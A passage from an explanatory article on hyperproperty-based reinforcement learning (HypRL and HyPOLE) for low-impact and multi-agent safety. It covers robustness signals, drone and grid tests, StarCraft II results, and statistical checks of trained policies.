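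Suppose low impact requires two thermostat readings to stay less than 2 degrees apart. If they differ by 0.5, 1 and 3 degrees at the first three steps, the robustness values are 1.5, 1 and −1, and the minimum is −1. A drawback of this signal is that once the difference has reached 3 degrees, the minimum stays at −1 or lower, so the agent gets no further penalty for letting it reach 3 again.

HypRL also trains all the policies together to satisfy the formula, including those for the "for all" runs. In its wildfire test, a medical drone can enter a burning area only after a firefighting drone has put out the fire there. The formula begins "for every path of the firefighter", but training produces a single firefighter policy that helps the medical drone. If a designer let such a policy control the residents of a house, training would make the residents accommodate the robot, whereas a verifier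 has to consider their worst possible behavior. The designer would also have to fix the baseline policy at the noop, so that training can't choose a baseline that makes the formula easier to satisfy.

None of the tests was about side effects. The closest required two agents to reach their goals on a grid without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with the same learning algorithm used alone and used with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions. The figures are averages after 1,000 training episodes.

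| Map | Steps: plain | Steps: shield | Steps: HypRL | Collisions: plain | Collisions: shield | Collisions: HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 | 17.4 | 7.58 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.46 | 75.2 | 11.90 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.99 | 11.50 | 12.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MIT | 41.28 | 33.46 | 23.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

HypRL was the fastest on three of the four maps. But on two of them its agents still collided, which the formula forbids. They collided more often than the plain agents there, but the differences are within the margin of error. In the wildfire on a 3 × 3 grid, HypRL cut the average number of steps to rescue all the victims from 787 to 144. On a 5 × 5 grid it took about 8,058 steps, while the agents with a hand-written reward failed to rescue them all within 10,000.

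HypRL assumes that every agent can see everything. *HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its agents have access to all the runs during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. An agent whose run depends on another's therefore also learns to predict the other run from what it observes. A low-impact robot would need something similar, since it can't observe the baseline.

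Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested HyPOLE mainly on battles from the video game StarCraft II. On one of the hardest maps, a formula that required the agents to hold a narrow passage raised the median win rate from under 5% to about 60%. But when the researchers removed the part of another formula that encouraged shooting at enemies, the agents won almost no battles. Similarly, an agent trained on a low-impact formula that doesn't mention the carpet would have no reason to avoid damaging it.

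### Checking the trained policy

Both papers prove that an optimal solution to the learning problem maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This does not guarantee safety, because the highest achievable probability may be too low and training may not find the optimum. HyPOLE's theorems also assume that the agents reconstruct the hidden runs correctly. Hsu and colleagues translated their formulas into robustness functions by hand, so a mistake in the translation could teach the agents to do something other than what the formula requires.

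Good test results don't close the gap either. HypRL's agents had no recorded collisions on the SUNY and MIT maps, but the averages come from only ten evaluations in each of ten training runs. If the evaluations are independent, ten without a collision show with 95% confidence only that a policy's probability of a collision in each evaluation is below 26%. Showing that it is below 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 evaluations of one policy without a collision.

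A designer should therefore stop training, freeze the policy, and check it against the original requirement. If the policy is simple enough to combine with the world model, the verifier can calculate the added risk and compare it with the limit. For a large neural network whose actions depend on everything it has seen, sampling pairs of runs is probably the only practical check. If the policy fails, the designer can raise λ, train again and repeat the check. But after many rounds a policy may pass by luck, so the final estimate should come from new runs that weren't used to choose the policy.
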